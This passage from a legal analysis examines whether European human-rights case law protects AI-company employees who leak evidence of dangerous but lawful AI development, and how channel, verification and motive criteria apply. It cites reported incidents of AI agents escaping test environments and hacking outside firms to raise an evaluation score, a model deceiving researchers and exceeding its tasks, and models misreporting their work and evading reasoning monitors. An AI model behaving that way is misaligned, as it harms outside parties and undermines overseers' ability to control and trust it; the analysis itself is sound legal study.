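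Other commentators are less concerned about the vagueness of the categories. Kafteranis and Andreadakis call the dissenters' reasoning "old-school" and welcome protection for people who report lawful events that can start a public debate. Voorhoof, writing for Inforrm, describes the change to the public interest criterion as the most innovative part of the judgment and expects national authorities to apply the Court's standards without further hesitation. Foegle also supports the broad view of the public interest in his Verfassungsblog article. The conditions he criticises as unpredictable are those on the whistleblower's motives and the duty to verify information.

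Voorhoof's expectation may be too optimistic for the third category, since a national judge would first have to decide whether it covers private companies. Employees have a stronger argument under the second category, because it clearly applies to companies and the Court in *Heinisch* considered a lawful shortcoming vitally important.

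## Whether dangerous but lawful AI development qualifies

An employee who reveals dangerous but lawful AI development would want to show that the information concerns a serious risk to the public, that creating or hiding the risk is reprehensible or at least controversial, and that the public could not realistically have learned about it otherwise. These points are inferred from *Heinisch*, *Halet* and *Boronyák*, and the Court has never set them out as a test. The third point helps but is not strictly required, since Halet won even though a colleague had already exposed his firm's tax rulings.

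Legal scholars and whistleblower organisations do not appear to have applied Article 10 to AI disclosures yet. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an American legal article, comes closest. It suggests whistleblowing as a response to opaque AI systems and to the trade secrecy and copyright rules that can keep them closed. But the US laws it discusses, such as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on corporate fraud, mostly protect people who report violations, so they offer little guidance on lawful dangers. *Discussion on the European Court of Human Rights’ Decision* (2023), an article in a Slovak law journal, concludes that *Halet* extended protection to more cases but made outcomes much less predictable.

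### Whether the risk is serious enough

AI developers supplied much of the 2026 evidence that their systems can be dangerous. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, an article from the progressive news site Common Dreams, says that Google, Meta and Anthropic also reported that AI systems had escaped from test environments and targeted real systems.

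In late September OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had disregarded instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI gave a milder description, saying the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November.

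General assessments of AI risk would help an employee less. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, the 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment, highlights risks to human autonomy and effects on the labour market. An employee could cite the report to show that AI risk matters to the community, but not to show that one company's model is dangerous.

A company could reply that the feared AI catastrophes are speculative and that experts disagree about them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the fears as a distraction but said that the laboratories would have to close if their models proved unsafe, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*. Company insiders also disagree. Some think the problem of controlling the most advanced models is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new ones, according to Mills's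 Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026), which drew on more than two dozen unnamed sources.

Disagreement among AI experts about the dangers is a reason to permit the debate, and a judge would not have to decide which experts are right. In *Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998), which the Grand Chamber cited in *Halet* for its general principles, the Court found that Switzerland had violated Article 10 because its courts had forbidden a researcher to say that food from microwave ovens was a danger to health. It did not matter that his opinion was a minority one, because it would be unreasonable to allow only generally accepted ideas in a field without certainty.

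*Hertel* has limited value for whistleblowers, however, because Hertel did not work for a microwave manufacturer and had no duty of loyalty to one. An employee who discloses confidential information needs more than a defensible opinion. Reporting an incident would be safer than predicting harm, because others can check whether a model used a password nobody had given it, whereas the claim that it could cause a catastrophe is a forecast. The chemist's warning in *Aghajanyan* shows that the danger need not have materialised before the employee speaks.

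The company's own statements may make it harder to call the risk speculative. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic listed "existential risks to humanity" among the risk factors in the prospectus for its stock market flotation. Such warnings protect companies against later complaints from investors that they weren't told of a risk, and are now routine. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study comparing corporate disclosures with AI incidents, reports that 72% of companies named AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023, among those in the S&P 500, an index of large US-listed firms. A judge might therefore give a prospectus little weight as evidence of a particular danger. But a company that had warned its investors of existential risks could hardly dismiss an employee's concern about them as fanciful.

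### Whether lawful conduct can be reprehensible

Legislators may have known about a risk and chosen to accept it. The EU left most pre-release research outside the AI Act, and in July 2026 it postponed the main duties on high-risk systems. A company could argue that neither an employee nor a judge should condemn what an elected parliament has allowed. The four joint dissenters in the European Court of Human Rights' *Halet* judgment lend this argument some support. They wrote that the assessment of a whistleblower's cause "must be free of any political or ideological considerations", and how fast AI should advance is a political question.

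Halet would also have lost under this argument, because Luxembourg allowed the tax arrangements he exposed. Besides, legislators can reconsider a law only if they find out what it permits in practice.

Being allowed to do research does not entitle a developer to hide the results. The AI Act's research exclusion shows that legislators did not want to burden research, but not that they considered a developer that discovers its model can break out of a test environment and tells nobody.

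Developers also try to influence what the law permits. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin, a podcast host who openly wants more public pressure on these companies, describes a leaked draft of a US bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the government could halt the training of a model only by persuading a single federal court that the risk was imminent, and each order would expire after 45 days. Such lobbying is lawful, but a company that has helped to write permissive rules is in a weaker position to present them as the public's independent judgment.

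The company's argument is stronger where legislators openly considered the exact conduct. Suppose an employee revealed only that a recruitment software company had not yet met the requirements for high-risk systems. The EU deliberately gave such companies until December 2027 to comply, so a judge would have little reason to call the delay reprehensible. The employee would need to show more, for example that the software was already harming applicants and that managers knew.

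A judge looking for a standard other than the law could use what developers consider responsible. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training its most advanced models without live internet access as "the responsible approach". It also says that the company monitors all internal uses of these models that involve tools, meaning software the model can operate. If a rival trained a comparable model with open internet access and no monitoring, an employee could cite the paper as evidence that a leading developer considers the practice irresponsible. The rival could answer that a policy one company adopted after a serious security failure is not an industry standard. The evidence would be more persuasive against OpenAI itself.

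If the judge did not find the conduct reprehensible, the employee could still argue that it was controversial. One of the best pieces of evidence is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 in which employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 initial signatories, including chief executives and chief scientists. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported more than 1,200 by the next day. AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that one signatory later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading laboratories.

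The statement is limited as evidence. The signatories did not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, and they did not accuse any company of wrongdoing. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so it does not document a dispute between staff and management. But it shows that many people who know the technology consider its pace a matter for governments, which makes it hard for an employer to dismiss the subject as internal.

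Politicians have also joined the debate. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that after Mills's article appeared in November, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to delay action until the following year. In paragraph 180 of *Halet*, the Grand Chamber held that the background to a disclosure may be crucial to how much weight the public interest carries. The same test result would therefore probably count for more in late 2026 than it would have a few years earlier.

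Most of this evidence is American, which should not matter much after *Halet*. The doubt about whether the third category covers private companies is a larger obstacle. An employee would have a stronger case if the information also concerned a public body, such as how the EU's AI Office handled a developer's incident report or why a ministry kept using a model after being warned about it.

### Whether the public could learn about it anyway

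AI companies already publish much about the dangers of their models. A major release usually comes with a system card, which reports on tests and safeguards. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes several unflattering findings from OpenAI's system card for its November models. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also let the outside research organisations METR and Redwood Research examine internal records after the Hugging Face attack. A company that discloses this much could argue that nobody needs to leak the rest.

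But the company still decides what to publish and when. System cards normally accompany a release, so the public may never see one for a model that stays inside the company. Mills's sources said both OpenAI and Anthropic had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Official reporting does not make up for this missing information, because under the AI Act providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities, not the public, as *Whose Risks Count?* notes.

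Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* argues that whistleblowing is probably the only way for the public, regulators and even AI workers to find out whether a company is keeping its voluntary promises. It adds that many potentially catastrophic risks could emerge long before a model is released. It also acknowledges that executives have reason to fear that employees will release trade secrets under the guise of whistleblowing.

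Media Defence, which intervened in *Halet*, made a similar argument about companies in general. It told the European Court of Human Rights that whistleblowers matter more where the press cannot obtain information from private entities, and gave the disclosures about Facebook and Boeing as examples. The Grand Chamber did not address this point in its assessment. There is some evidence that publicity can change how companies behave. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research that injuries at US mines fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings, and that AI providers reduced their systems' error gaps after an independent audit made the gaps public.

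An employee would not need to prove that the subject was completely secret. A judge could compare what the company had published with what the employee revealed. A document that contradicts a system card would add much more to public knowledge than one that only adds technical detail about a risk the card already describes. The published account may also be too vague for people to understand what went wrong. Someone who read only that GPT-6.1 Astra had difficulties with scope and authorisation might not realise that it had reportedly tried to deceive the researchers testing it.

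Outside assessors could weaken the employee's argument that only a leak could have informed the public. In October OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with third-party safety assessors, in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. An employee will struggle to make the argument if these assessors have full access and can publish what they find, but can still make it if they need the company's permission to publish.

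That statement concerned the real dispute closest to the situation discussed here. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for what it called violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Korbak said the company had told him it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, and he said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

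A US court would not apply Article 10 to the dispute. A European judge would need to know exactly what information the researchers allegedly shared before assessing the public interest, and that is not publicly known. Methods for monitoring an AI system that had attacked other companies would probably qualify, but unrelated commercial plans would not, even if a safety researcher passed them to a safety organisation.

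### How four kinds of disclosure compare

The table grades four disclosures that an AI employee might make, assuming the company has broken no law. The grades are inferences from the Court's reasoning and cover only the public interest criterion, so a disclosure with a high grade could still fail on another criterion.

| Disclosure | Most plausible category | Strength of the public interest |
|---|---|---|
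| A dangerous test result that the company concealed | Reprehensible conduct | Strong |
| A safety commitment that the company quietly broke | Reprehensible conduct | Fairly strong if the commitment protected people from serious harm |
| Internal use of a model known to exceed its instructions | Reprehensible conduct if the safeguards are poor, otherwise the third category | Moderate |
| A general belief that the company is moving too fast | The third category at most, and often not whistleblowing at all | Weak |

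Suppose a company's testers find that a model can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, but the company offers the model to customers and tells them it found no such ability. The risk is specific, and the people it threatens cannot protect themselves because they do not know about it. The closest precedent is *Heinisch*, where patients depended on staff to report poor care. If the company also withheld the result from a regulator entitled to it, the conduct would be unlawful and the public interest in disclosure would be stronger.

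The company's response to a test result matters as much as the result. When OpenAI found problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, it held the model back and gave a reason. An employee who then leaked the test data could argue that the public needed a fuller account, but could not easily call the company's decision reprehensible, so the disclosure would fit the third category better. The employee could more easily call the company's conduct reprehensible if it had concealed the same results to release the model on schedule.

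Breaking a voluntary promise can be reprehensible if the company continues to benefit from the promise after abandoning it. For example, if OpenAI reconnected its training systems to the internet while still telling the public that it trained its models offline, people would be relying on a protection that no longer existed. Missing a deadline for publishing a routine report would matter much less. A company may also have good reasons to change a safety policy, and if it announces the change, there is nothing for a whistleblower to expose.

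Voluntary promises matter more where governments accept them in place of rules. Tom's Hardware reports that US technology executives promised to "self-police" AI development at a White House meeting in 2026. If legislators decide not to regulate because of such promises, the companies can no longer argue that the law permits them to break the promises in secret. The employee could rely on the third category as a fallback, because the disclosure would show whether the government's approach was working. A promise to customers or investors may be legally enforceable, in which case breaking it could count as unlawful conduct.

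**Internal use of an unreliable model.** A model used only inside a company can still be a matter of public concern, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." But developers have to run a model to find and correct its faults, and OpenAI openly says that its staff use models internally before release. An employee who revealed only that colleagues were working with an imperfect model would be describing normal practice.

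A judge would therefore need to know what managers knew and what they did about it. Giving a model access to customer data and the open internet after it exceeded its limits in tests could reasonably count as reprehensible. Using it in an isolated system under constant monitoring probably could not, though people might still disagree about whether the company should use it. If the model had already broken into someone else's computers, the company might also have acted unlawfully. But criminal laws on hacking generally require intent, which would be hard to prove if nobody told the model to do it.

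Several people have left AI companies with general warnings. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in February 2026 that "the world is in peril", according to Scripps News. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn and wrote that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough, according to thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*. These opinions concern a subject of great public interest but reveal little confidential information on their own. The Court would probably treat a similar statement as ordinary speech, as in *Herbai*, and it might be easier to defend than a leak because the speaker had broken no confidence.

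A general belief is more useful to the public when the employee can support it with specific facts. For example, an internal schedule showing that managers had cut a safety test from six weeks to three days could move the disclosure into the second category if the shorter test missed a serious danger. The accounts Mills collected in November include both kinds. The fear that executives would put profits before safety is a general belief, which other employees may not share. The claim that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them is much more specific, and internal test records could confirm or refute it.

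## Judging how the disclosure was made: channel, checking and motive

An employee can reveal something the public badly needs to know and still lose their case because of how they disclosed it. Under the Guja criteria, a judge also considers where the employee took the information, whether they checked it and why they disclosed it. Employees at AI companies have more control over these three criteria than over the others, because they can prepare for them before they speak.

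### When an employee may bypass the employer

In *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights confirmed that employees should, as far as possible, first report to a superior or another competent authority. It considers internal reporting the best way, in principle, to reconcile the duty of loyalty with the public interest. Employees may go to the public only as a last resort, where reporting to a superior or another competent authority is clearly impracticable (paragraph 121).

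This order of priority is not absolute. Under paragraph 122, an employee may go outside directly in situations such as these:

- The internal channel is unreliable or ineffective.
- The employee is likely to suffer retaliation.
- The information concerns the very essence of the employer's activity.

The Court calls this "external reporting" and uses the term for both outside authorities and the media. Two cases in the European Court of Human Rights' factsheet show that the choice between the two still matters. The intelligence officer in *Bucur and Toma* had no official procedure to follow, and the irregularities he had found directly concerned his superiors. He first went to a member of the parliamentary commission that supervised the service, which the Court took as a sign that he was not only seeking the largest possible audience. In *Marchenko*, the Court said that the teacher should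 have gone to the director's superior or another authority before accusing the director in public. The teacher could also have used legal means to challenge the official investigations he considered ineffective.

An employee who goes to a regulator before a newspaper is usually in a stronger position. But under paragraph 123 of *Halet*, the right channel depends on the circumstances of each case, in line with the 2014 recommendation.

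*Gawlik v. Liechtenstein* (2021) shows how closely the European Court of Human Rights examines whether a reporting channel works. Gawlik's hospital had an online form for anonymous reports, but at first the chief physician he suspected of euthanasia handled them alone. Three other people had taken over by the summer of 2014, but nobody could show that the hospital had told its staff in time. The Court accepted that Gawlik could assume the form would achieve nothing. It thought the hospital's director or a member of its foundation board could have dealt with the matter quickly, but left open whether Gawlik had to approach them. The suspected offences were serious, and he might have been liable himself if he had not reported them.

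An AI company that sets up an independent channel therefore also has to tell its staff who reads the reports. If employees reasonably believe that the head of the team they are complaining about will see their report, a judge may not expect them to use the channel.

### When the employer's ordinary business is legal

The Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights excused Halet from reporting internally because his firm's business was lawful and normal, so there was no wrongdoing he could ask his superiors to stop (paragraph 171). It held that in such a situation only going directly to an external channel is likely to be effective. An employee may then report externally straight away, including "where necessary" to the media (paragraph 172). The Court drew on an argument by the Maison des Lanceurs d'Alerte, which intervened in the case, that whistleblowing sometimes works only through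 the press.

This exception is valuable to anyone who reveals lawful AI dangers, but the Grand Chamber heard little opposition to it, because Luxembourg and Halet agreed that he had met the channel criterion (paragraph 167). In the national proceedings, however, the Attorney-General had argued that Halet had other ways to express himself on the subject without violating professional secrecy. An AI company could make the same argument against a researcher who leaked test results instead of publishing an opinion article. The researcher could reply that an opinion without evidence would have added little to what other critics had already told the public.

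The words "where necessary" also allow a judge to ask whether an outside authority could have dealt with the problem. Article 82 of the AI Act, for example, lets a national authority act on a risk from a compliant high-risk system, so an employee who knew about such a risk would need to explain why they went to the press first. This would be easier to explain if the risk came from a model that the company uses only internally and no authority clearly has power over it.

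### An AI company that has promised to act on reports

Suppose an AI company lets employees report safety concerns anonymously, investigates every report and has promised to delay a release if it finds a serious danger. A researcher discovers that a new model can get around its safeguards. Building and testing models is the company's normal business, and releasing this one would be legal, so the wording of paragraph 172 would allow the researcher to go straight to a journalist.

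A judge would probably still expect the researcher to use the channel first, because the reasons behind the exception don't seem to apply here. An accountancy firm was not going to give up a profitable and legal service because one employee objected to it, whereas this company has said that it will change its plans in response to this kind of finding. In paragraph 187 of *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights also recognised that the company itself may be the one to put things right. An employer could add that internal findings affect decisions in the industry, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests.

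That conclusion depends on what the company has promised. A promise to investigate defects in a model does not help an employee who is concerned about the company's whole strategy. The table gives the likely answer in four situations, inferred from *Halet*, *Guja* and *Gawlik*. The Court has not ruled on any of these situations.

| Situation at the AI company | Could the employee go outside without reporting internally? |
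|---|---|
| A team skipped a safety test that company policy requires | Probably not, because the policy gives managers a reason to correct the mistake |
| Company leaders have decided to use unreliable models for internal work, and the employee has records of the resulting incidents | Probably yes, because the employee would be asking the company to stop its normal business |
| The executive who reviews safety reports approved the dangerous release | The employee need not report to that executive, but might have to try the board or another independent recipient |
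| Colleagues have already reported the danger, and the chief executive has decided to accept it | Probably yes, because another report would only repeat what the company has rejected |

A promise also loses its value if the company breaks it. Guja and Heinisch both reported outside their organisations after their superiors had left a known problem unresolved, but the Court has not set a minimum waiting period. An AI company can release a model within days of a test, so an employee should not have to wait months for a reply if the danger would arise on release.

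Fear of retaliation is a separate reason for disclosing outside the company, even if the internal channel otherwise works, but the employee would need some facts to support it. A manager's written threat would be strong evidence. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers would be weaker evidence for one of their former colleagues, because the company denies dismissing them for raising concerns.

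### An electricity worker who lost and a metro worker who won

*Bathellier v. France* and *Gadzhiyev and Gostev v. Russia* show that the channel does not decide a case by itself. Bathellier lost despite writing to a prefect, which was more discreet than going to the press.

In *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights later gave a second explanation for the result in *Bathellier*, besides the exaggeration and personal considerations that had counted against the employee. It cited the case together with *Stanciulescu v. Romania (no. 2)* (2011) as examples of employees who knew about internal channels, did not use them and gave no convincing reason. The Court said that such cases did not involve whistleblowing, although its registry lists *Bathellier* among its whistleblowing cases. The two explanations are compatible, since an employee can choose the wrong channel and also overstate the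 problem. But *Bathellier* was decided in 2010, before the Committee of Ministers recommended a more flexible approach to channels, so a court might now be less strict about the choice of channel.

The Moscow Metro dismissed its employee Gostev after he spoke directly to the media in two interviews about frequent technical incidents. The Russian courts reasoned that he knew the procedure for speaking to the press and had ignored it, according to Impunity Watch's *Russia Violates Freedom of Expression in Recent ECHR Case*. In their view, the dismissal restricted only how he exercised his freedom of expression and did not infringe it.

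The Court disagreed in October 2024 and found violations for Gostev and Gadzhiyev, a police officer who had spoken publicly about corruption. Their allegations concerned the safety of the Metro and the effectiveness and security of police operations, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Judgment concerning the Russian Federation* (2024). Many police officers had backed up Gadzhiyev's account. JURIST's *ECHR rules Russia violated freedom of expression* (2024) reports that the Court accepted that Gostev aimed to improve working conditions and noted that his information was not confidential.

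The last point probably explains much of the difference from a typical leak. Gostev had broken a rule requiring approval for interviews, but had not disclosed a secret. AI companies may also require staff to clear every interview with the press office. A European court should not uphold a dismissal simply because an employee broke such a rule to discuss a danger to the public. The judgment is less useful to an employee who gives a journalist confidential test records, and that employee would still have to justify the choice of channel.

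### The doctor who did not check the paper files

An employee does not have to prove that the information is true when they disclose it. In paragraph 125 of *Halet*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that whistleblowers rarely know the full picture and that a later investigation may show they were wrong. But they must have verified the information carefully, as far as the circumstances allowed. In *Gawlik*, the Court found no violation of Article 10 in the dismissal of an employee who was sincere but had not done this.

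Lothar Gawlik became deputy chief physician of internal medicine at Liechtenstein's only public hospital in June 2013. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment, another doctor told him in 2014 about an unusual rise in deaths. On 9 September he searched the electronic medical records and found four patients who had died after receiving morphine. He concluded that his superior, Dr H., had practised active euthanasia.

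The president of a parliamentary control committee had received anonymous complaints about the hospital and met Gawlik that same day. Gawlik told him of his suspicions and, on the president's advice, filed a criminal complaint two days later. The police seized the patients' paper files and questioned Dr H. On 19 September, after another search of the electronic records, Gawlik reported six more deaths.

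Gawlik knew that the electronic records were incomplete. The full information was in the paper files, which he could have consulted at any time. A member of the hospital's foundation board examined those files and concluded that all ten patients had received proper palliative care. Two outside experts, one working for the hospital and one for the investigating judge, agreed. They found that Dr H. had given morphine to treat the patients' symptoms and had not caused their deaths. The hospital dismissed Gawlik without notice on 17 October, and he and his family had to leave Liechtenstein because he would lose his residence permit.

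Gawlik sued for about 600,000 Swiss francs. He lost at first instance, but an appeal court awarded him 125,000 francs in unpaid salary. It reasoned that the prosecutors' decision to open proceedings against Dr H. confirmed that the suspicions had some basis. The Supreme Court reversed this judgment. The Constitutional Court then rejected Gawlik's complaint. It accepted that his suspicions were understandable on the electronic records alone, but the paper files would have shown him at once that he was wrong.

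The Strasbourg Court unanimously found no violation. It did not doubt that Gawlik believed what he reported, and recognised that he must have thought he had to act quickly to stop further deaths. But it held that an accusation of killing patients was so grave that he had to check it first, especially as a senior and highly qualified employee, and looking at the paper files would not have taken long. The public interest in an unverified suspicion could not outweigh the reputations of the hospital and Dr H. The prosecutors' duty of confidentiality did not help him much, because an investigation into such an accusation was likely to reach the press.

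The Court should have answered some of Gawlik's arguments more fully. He said that his employer would have noticed him searching the paper files, but the Court did not address this in its assessment. Liechtenstein law also required doctors to notify the public health authorities if their findings raised a suspicion that a crime had caused a death. The Court mentioned his possible liability only when it discussed the reporting channel. It could have explained how a doctor should reconcile a legal duty to report a suspicion with a duty to verify it. Gawlik, though, could probably have done both within a day.

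A panel refused to refer *Gawlik* to the Grand Chamber on 1 June 2021, according to Whistleblower-Netzwerk's *Offener Brief an die Grosse Kammer des EGMR Gawlik vs Liechtenstein* (2021). The refusal is weak evidence about the merits, because the panel accepts only about 5% of requests and does not vote on whether it agrees with the Chamber. The later judgment in *Halet* matters more, because there the Grand Chamber adopted the same rule and cited Gawlik's failure to check as an example of what the rule excludes.

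### Reporting a rumour

Gawlik misread the evidence he had, whereas the applicant in *Soares v. Portugal* (2016), a chief corporal in the National Republican Guard, had none. He emailed the inspectorate responsible for the force to say that a commander was misusing public money. He said he wanted the inspectorate to investigate, but admitted that he was repeating a rumour. The Portuguese courts convicted him of aggravated defamation, and the European Court of Human Rights found no violation.

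Soares had chosen a discreet and apparently appropriate recipient, but this did not make up for his lack of evidence. The lack of evidence was also why the Court did not find that he had acted in good faith, a finding it later made for Gawlik.

In another Portuguese case, *Bargão and Domingos Correia v. Portugal* (2012), two members of the public wrote to the Ministry of Health about an administrative assistant at a health centre, who they said ignored his working hours and exploited vulnerable patients. They were also convicted of aggravated defamation, but the Court found a violation, partly because the national courts had ignored available evidence about the assistant's conduct. The applicants did not work at the health centre, so the decision was not about employees, but it suggests that a report to a supervisory body is much easier to defend if some evidence supports it.

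An AI employee who hears from a friend in another team that a model "tried to escape" is in a similar position to Soares. They could ask the friend for the test record, ask the team responsible, or report the claim internally as a rumour. Telling a journalist that the model had tried to escape would be much riskier.

### Checking a test result

Employees of AI companies often start with evidence like Gawlik's electronic records, such as a score on a dashboard or a short extract in a chat message. The equivalent of the paper files is the full record of the test, which shows the instructions the model received, the tools it could use and what it did. An employee who can open this record should read it before disclosing the result. They should also find out whether the testers had switched off the safeguards, whether they used the version the company plans to release, and whether somebody has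 already traced the result to a scoring error.

How the employee words the claim also matters. Suppose testers turned off a model's safeguards and ran a simulated cyberattack 20 times, and the model succeeded six times. That is a success rate of 30%, but with so few runs, a standard 95% confidence interval extends from about 12% to 54%. If the employee says that the model succeeded in six of 20 runs with its safeguards off, others can check the claim against the record, whereas saying that the model can break into any company goes far beyond the evidence.

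The company's reassurances can have the same weakness. If a model did nothing dangerous in 100 independent runs, the true rate of dangerous behaviour could still be as high as about 3% at the same level of confidence. An employee who pointed this out would be accusing the company of drawing too strong a conclusion from its test, not of lying.

The duty to verify goes only as far as the circumstances permit. An employee without access to the full records does not have to break into a restricted system, and doing so could give the employer another reason to punish them. If repeating a test would take three weeks and the company plans to release the model the next day, the employee could reasonably disclose the first result and say that nobody has repeated it. A judge would probably expect more checking from a senior safety researcher than from an office assistant who came across the same document,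 because the Court relied on Gawlik's seniority and expertise.

### Checking a forecast

A forecast is harder to verify because no document can show in advance that it is right, and the outcome may not settle the matter either. A researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that a model will cause a serious accident within a year could still have been sound if no accident happens. The Court does not appear to have explained how the duty to verify applies to probabilities.

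The employee can still check the facts behind the estimate. For the 10% figure, they might cite how often the model ignored instructions in tests, how many customers would use it and how often the safeguards failed. They could also explain the assumptions linking these facts to an accident and mention the main evidence against those assumptions. If the underlying facts were accurate and the reasoning honest, *Hertel* suggests that the claim should not fail because other experts disagree.

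Exaggeration counted heavily against Bathellier. In *Kudeshkina v. Russia* (2009), however, the European Court of Human Rights treated a judge's statements as fair comment on a matter of great public importance, even if she had exaggerated and generalised to some extent. She had publicly accused senior court and prosecution officials of putting pressure on her and claimed that pressure on judges was common. The generalisation may have been easier to accept because she was describing pressure that she said she had experienced herself.

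A researcher should therefore keep the forecast separate from the evidence. A judge could accept that the test records are genuine even if the forecast seems too pessimistic. If the researcher presents the forecast as fact, doubts about it could make the whole disclosure less credible.

### Grievances, payment and personal attacks

A grudge, the hope of gain or another ulterior motive counts against an employee's good faith (*Halet*, paragraph 128), but it does not automatically remove all protection. In *Guja*, the European Court of Human Rights said that acting on a personal grievance or for money "would not justify a particularly strong level of protection".

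The timing of the complaint weakened the applicant's case in *Langner v. Germany* (2015). Langner headed a subdivision of a municipal housing office. At a staff meeting and later in writing, he accused the deputy mayor of "perversion of justice" over a demolition order from two years earlier. By then the deputy mayor was planning to dissolve Langner's subdivision. Germany's Federal Labour Court found that he had spoken out of personal misgivings about the deputy mayor, not to expose an unacceptable situation. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this finding and held that the case did not involve whistleblowing. It also noted that he had not taken his concerns to the mayor or the prosecuting authority.

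An AI company could make the same argument about a safety researcher who kept quiet about a dangerous test result until managers decided to close the researcher's team. The researcher's answer would be stronger if closing the team created the danger, for example because nobody else would test the next model. A dated internal warning from before the decision would help even more. The Armenian courts should have considered Aghajanyan's years of internal warnings, among other facts.

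Having a personal stake in the subject is not by itself a grudge. Gostev wanted better working conditions, which presumably would have benefited him too, and he still won. Wanting the company to behave differently is not an ulterior motive either, since the Grand Chamber described change as one of the purposes of whistleblowing. An AI researcher who openly believes that the industry should slow down is therefore not acting in bad faith just because the disclosure supports that view. The company would have a better argument if the researcher had left out test results that pointed the other way.

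**Payment.** In *Norman v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a prison officer had sold a journalist information about his prison. The European Court of Human Rights' registry explains that this was not whistleblowing because the public interest was not the officer's sole concern, and the Court found no violation. Taken literally, "sole" would exclude many whistleblowers, because people often have mixed motives. *Gostev* suggests that the Court is not always so strict. But if an AI employee sold documents to a newspaper, the company could easily argue that this was not whistleblowing, even if the documents revealed a real danger.

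**Attacks on individuals.** In *Balenović v. Croatia* (2010), the national oil company dismissed an employee who had criticised its business policy in the press, disclosed inside information and accused managers of fraud. The Court rejected her complaint as manifestly ill-founded, stressing that a speaker's duties depend on their situation, the means they use and the authenticity of the information. In *Halet*, the Grand Chamber contrasted Balenović's case with that of Heinisch, who had not sought maximum attention. The journalist in *Matúz* had also benefited from avoiding gratuitous attacks. An AI employee would do better to describe what managers decided and why it was dangerous than to call them criminals.

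These cases are in some tension with the channel exception in *Halet*. Going straight to the media can suggest that an employee wants attention, but it may also be the only effective way to expose a lawful practice. Halet contacted a journalist without trying any internal channel and still satisfied the good-faith criterion. The Luxembourg Court of Appeal had found that he acted neither for profit nor to harm his employer. An employee who goes to the press first should therefore be able to explain why no other recipient would have been effective.

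National judges usually decide what the motive was. The Strasbourg Court relied on the German courts' view of Langner's motive, and in Gawlik's case it noted that the Liechtenstein courts had found no personal motive. An employee who loses on this point in the national courts will struggle to reverse the finding in Strasbourg unless those courts ignored important evidence.

### Shares and jobs at competitors

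Many AI employees own shares or options in their company, so they lose money if their disclosure lowers the share price. This is some evidence that they did not act for profit. An employee who sells their shares the day before the disclosure, or bets that the price will fall, would have an obvious financial motive and might also have broken the rules on insider dealing. The Court's approach to honest mistakes, which it took from Resolution 1729 of the Parliamentary Assembly, excludes people who pursue "unlawful or unethical objectives".

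A new job at a competitor is more ambiguous. AI researchers often move between laboratories, and someone may leave a company because it ignored their warnings. It would help a judge to know when the employee accepted the offer, who received the information and what it contained. A researcher who reported a danger internally, resigned when nothing happened, told a regulator and only then looked for work would have a good answer to any accusation of disloyalty, but one who leaked the old employer's training methods after signing a contract with the competitor would not. If the researcher gave the information only to the competitor, they would hardly be informing the public.

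Shares in a competitor could create the same suspicion, particularly if the disclosure delays the old employer's product. The employee should tell the recipient about the conflict of interest at the start. This would make it harder for the company to claim later that the employee had hidden it, though the motive would remain.

### The Directive's approach to motive

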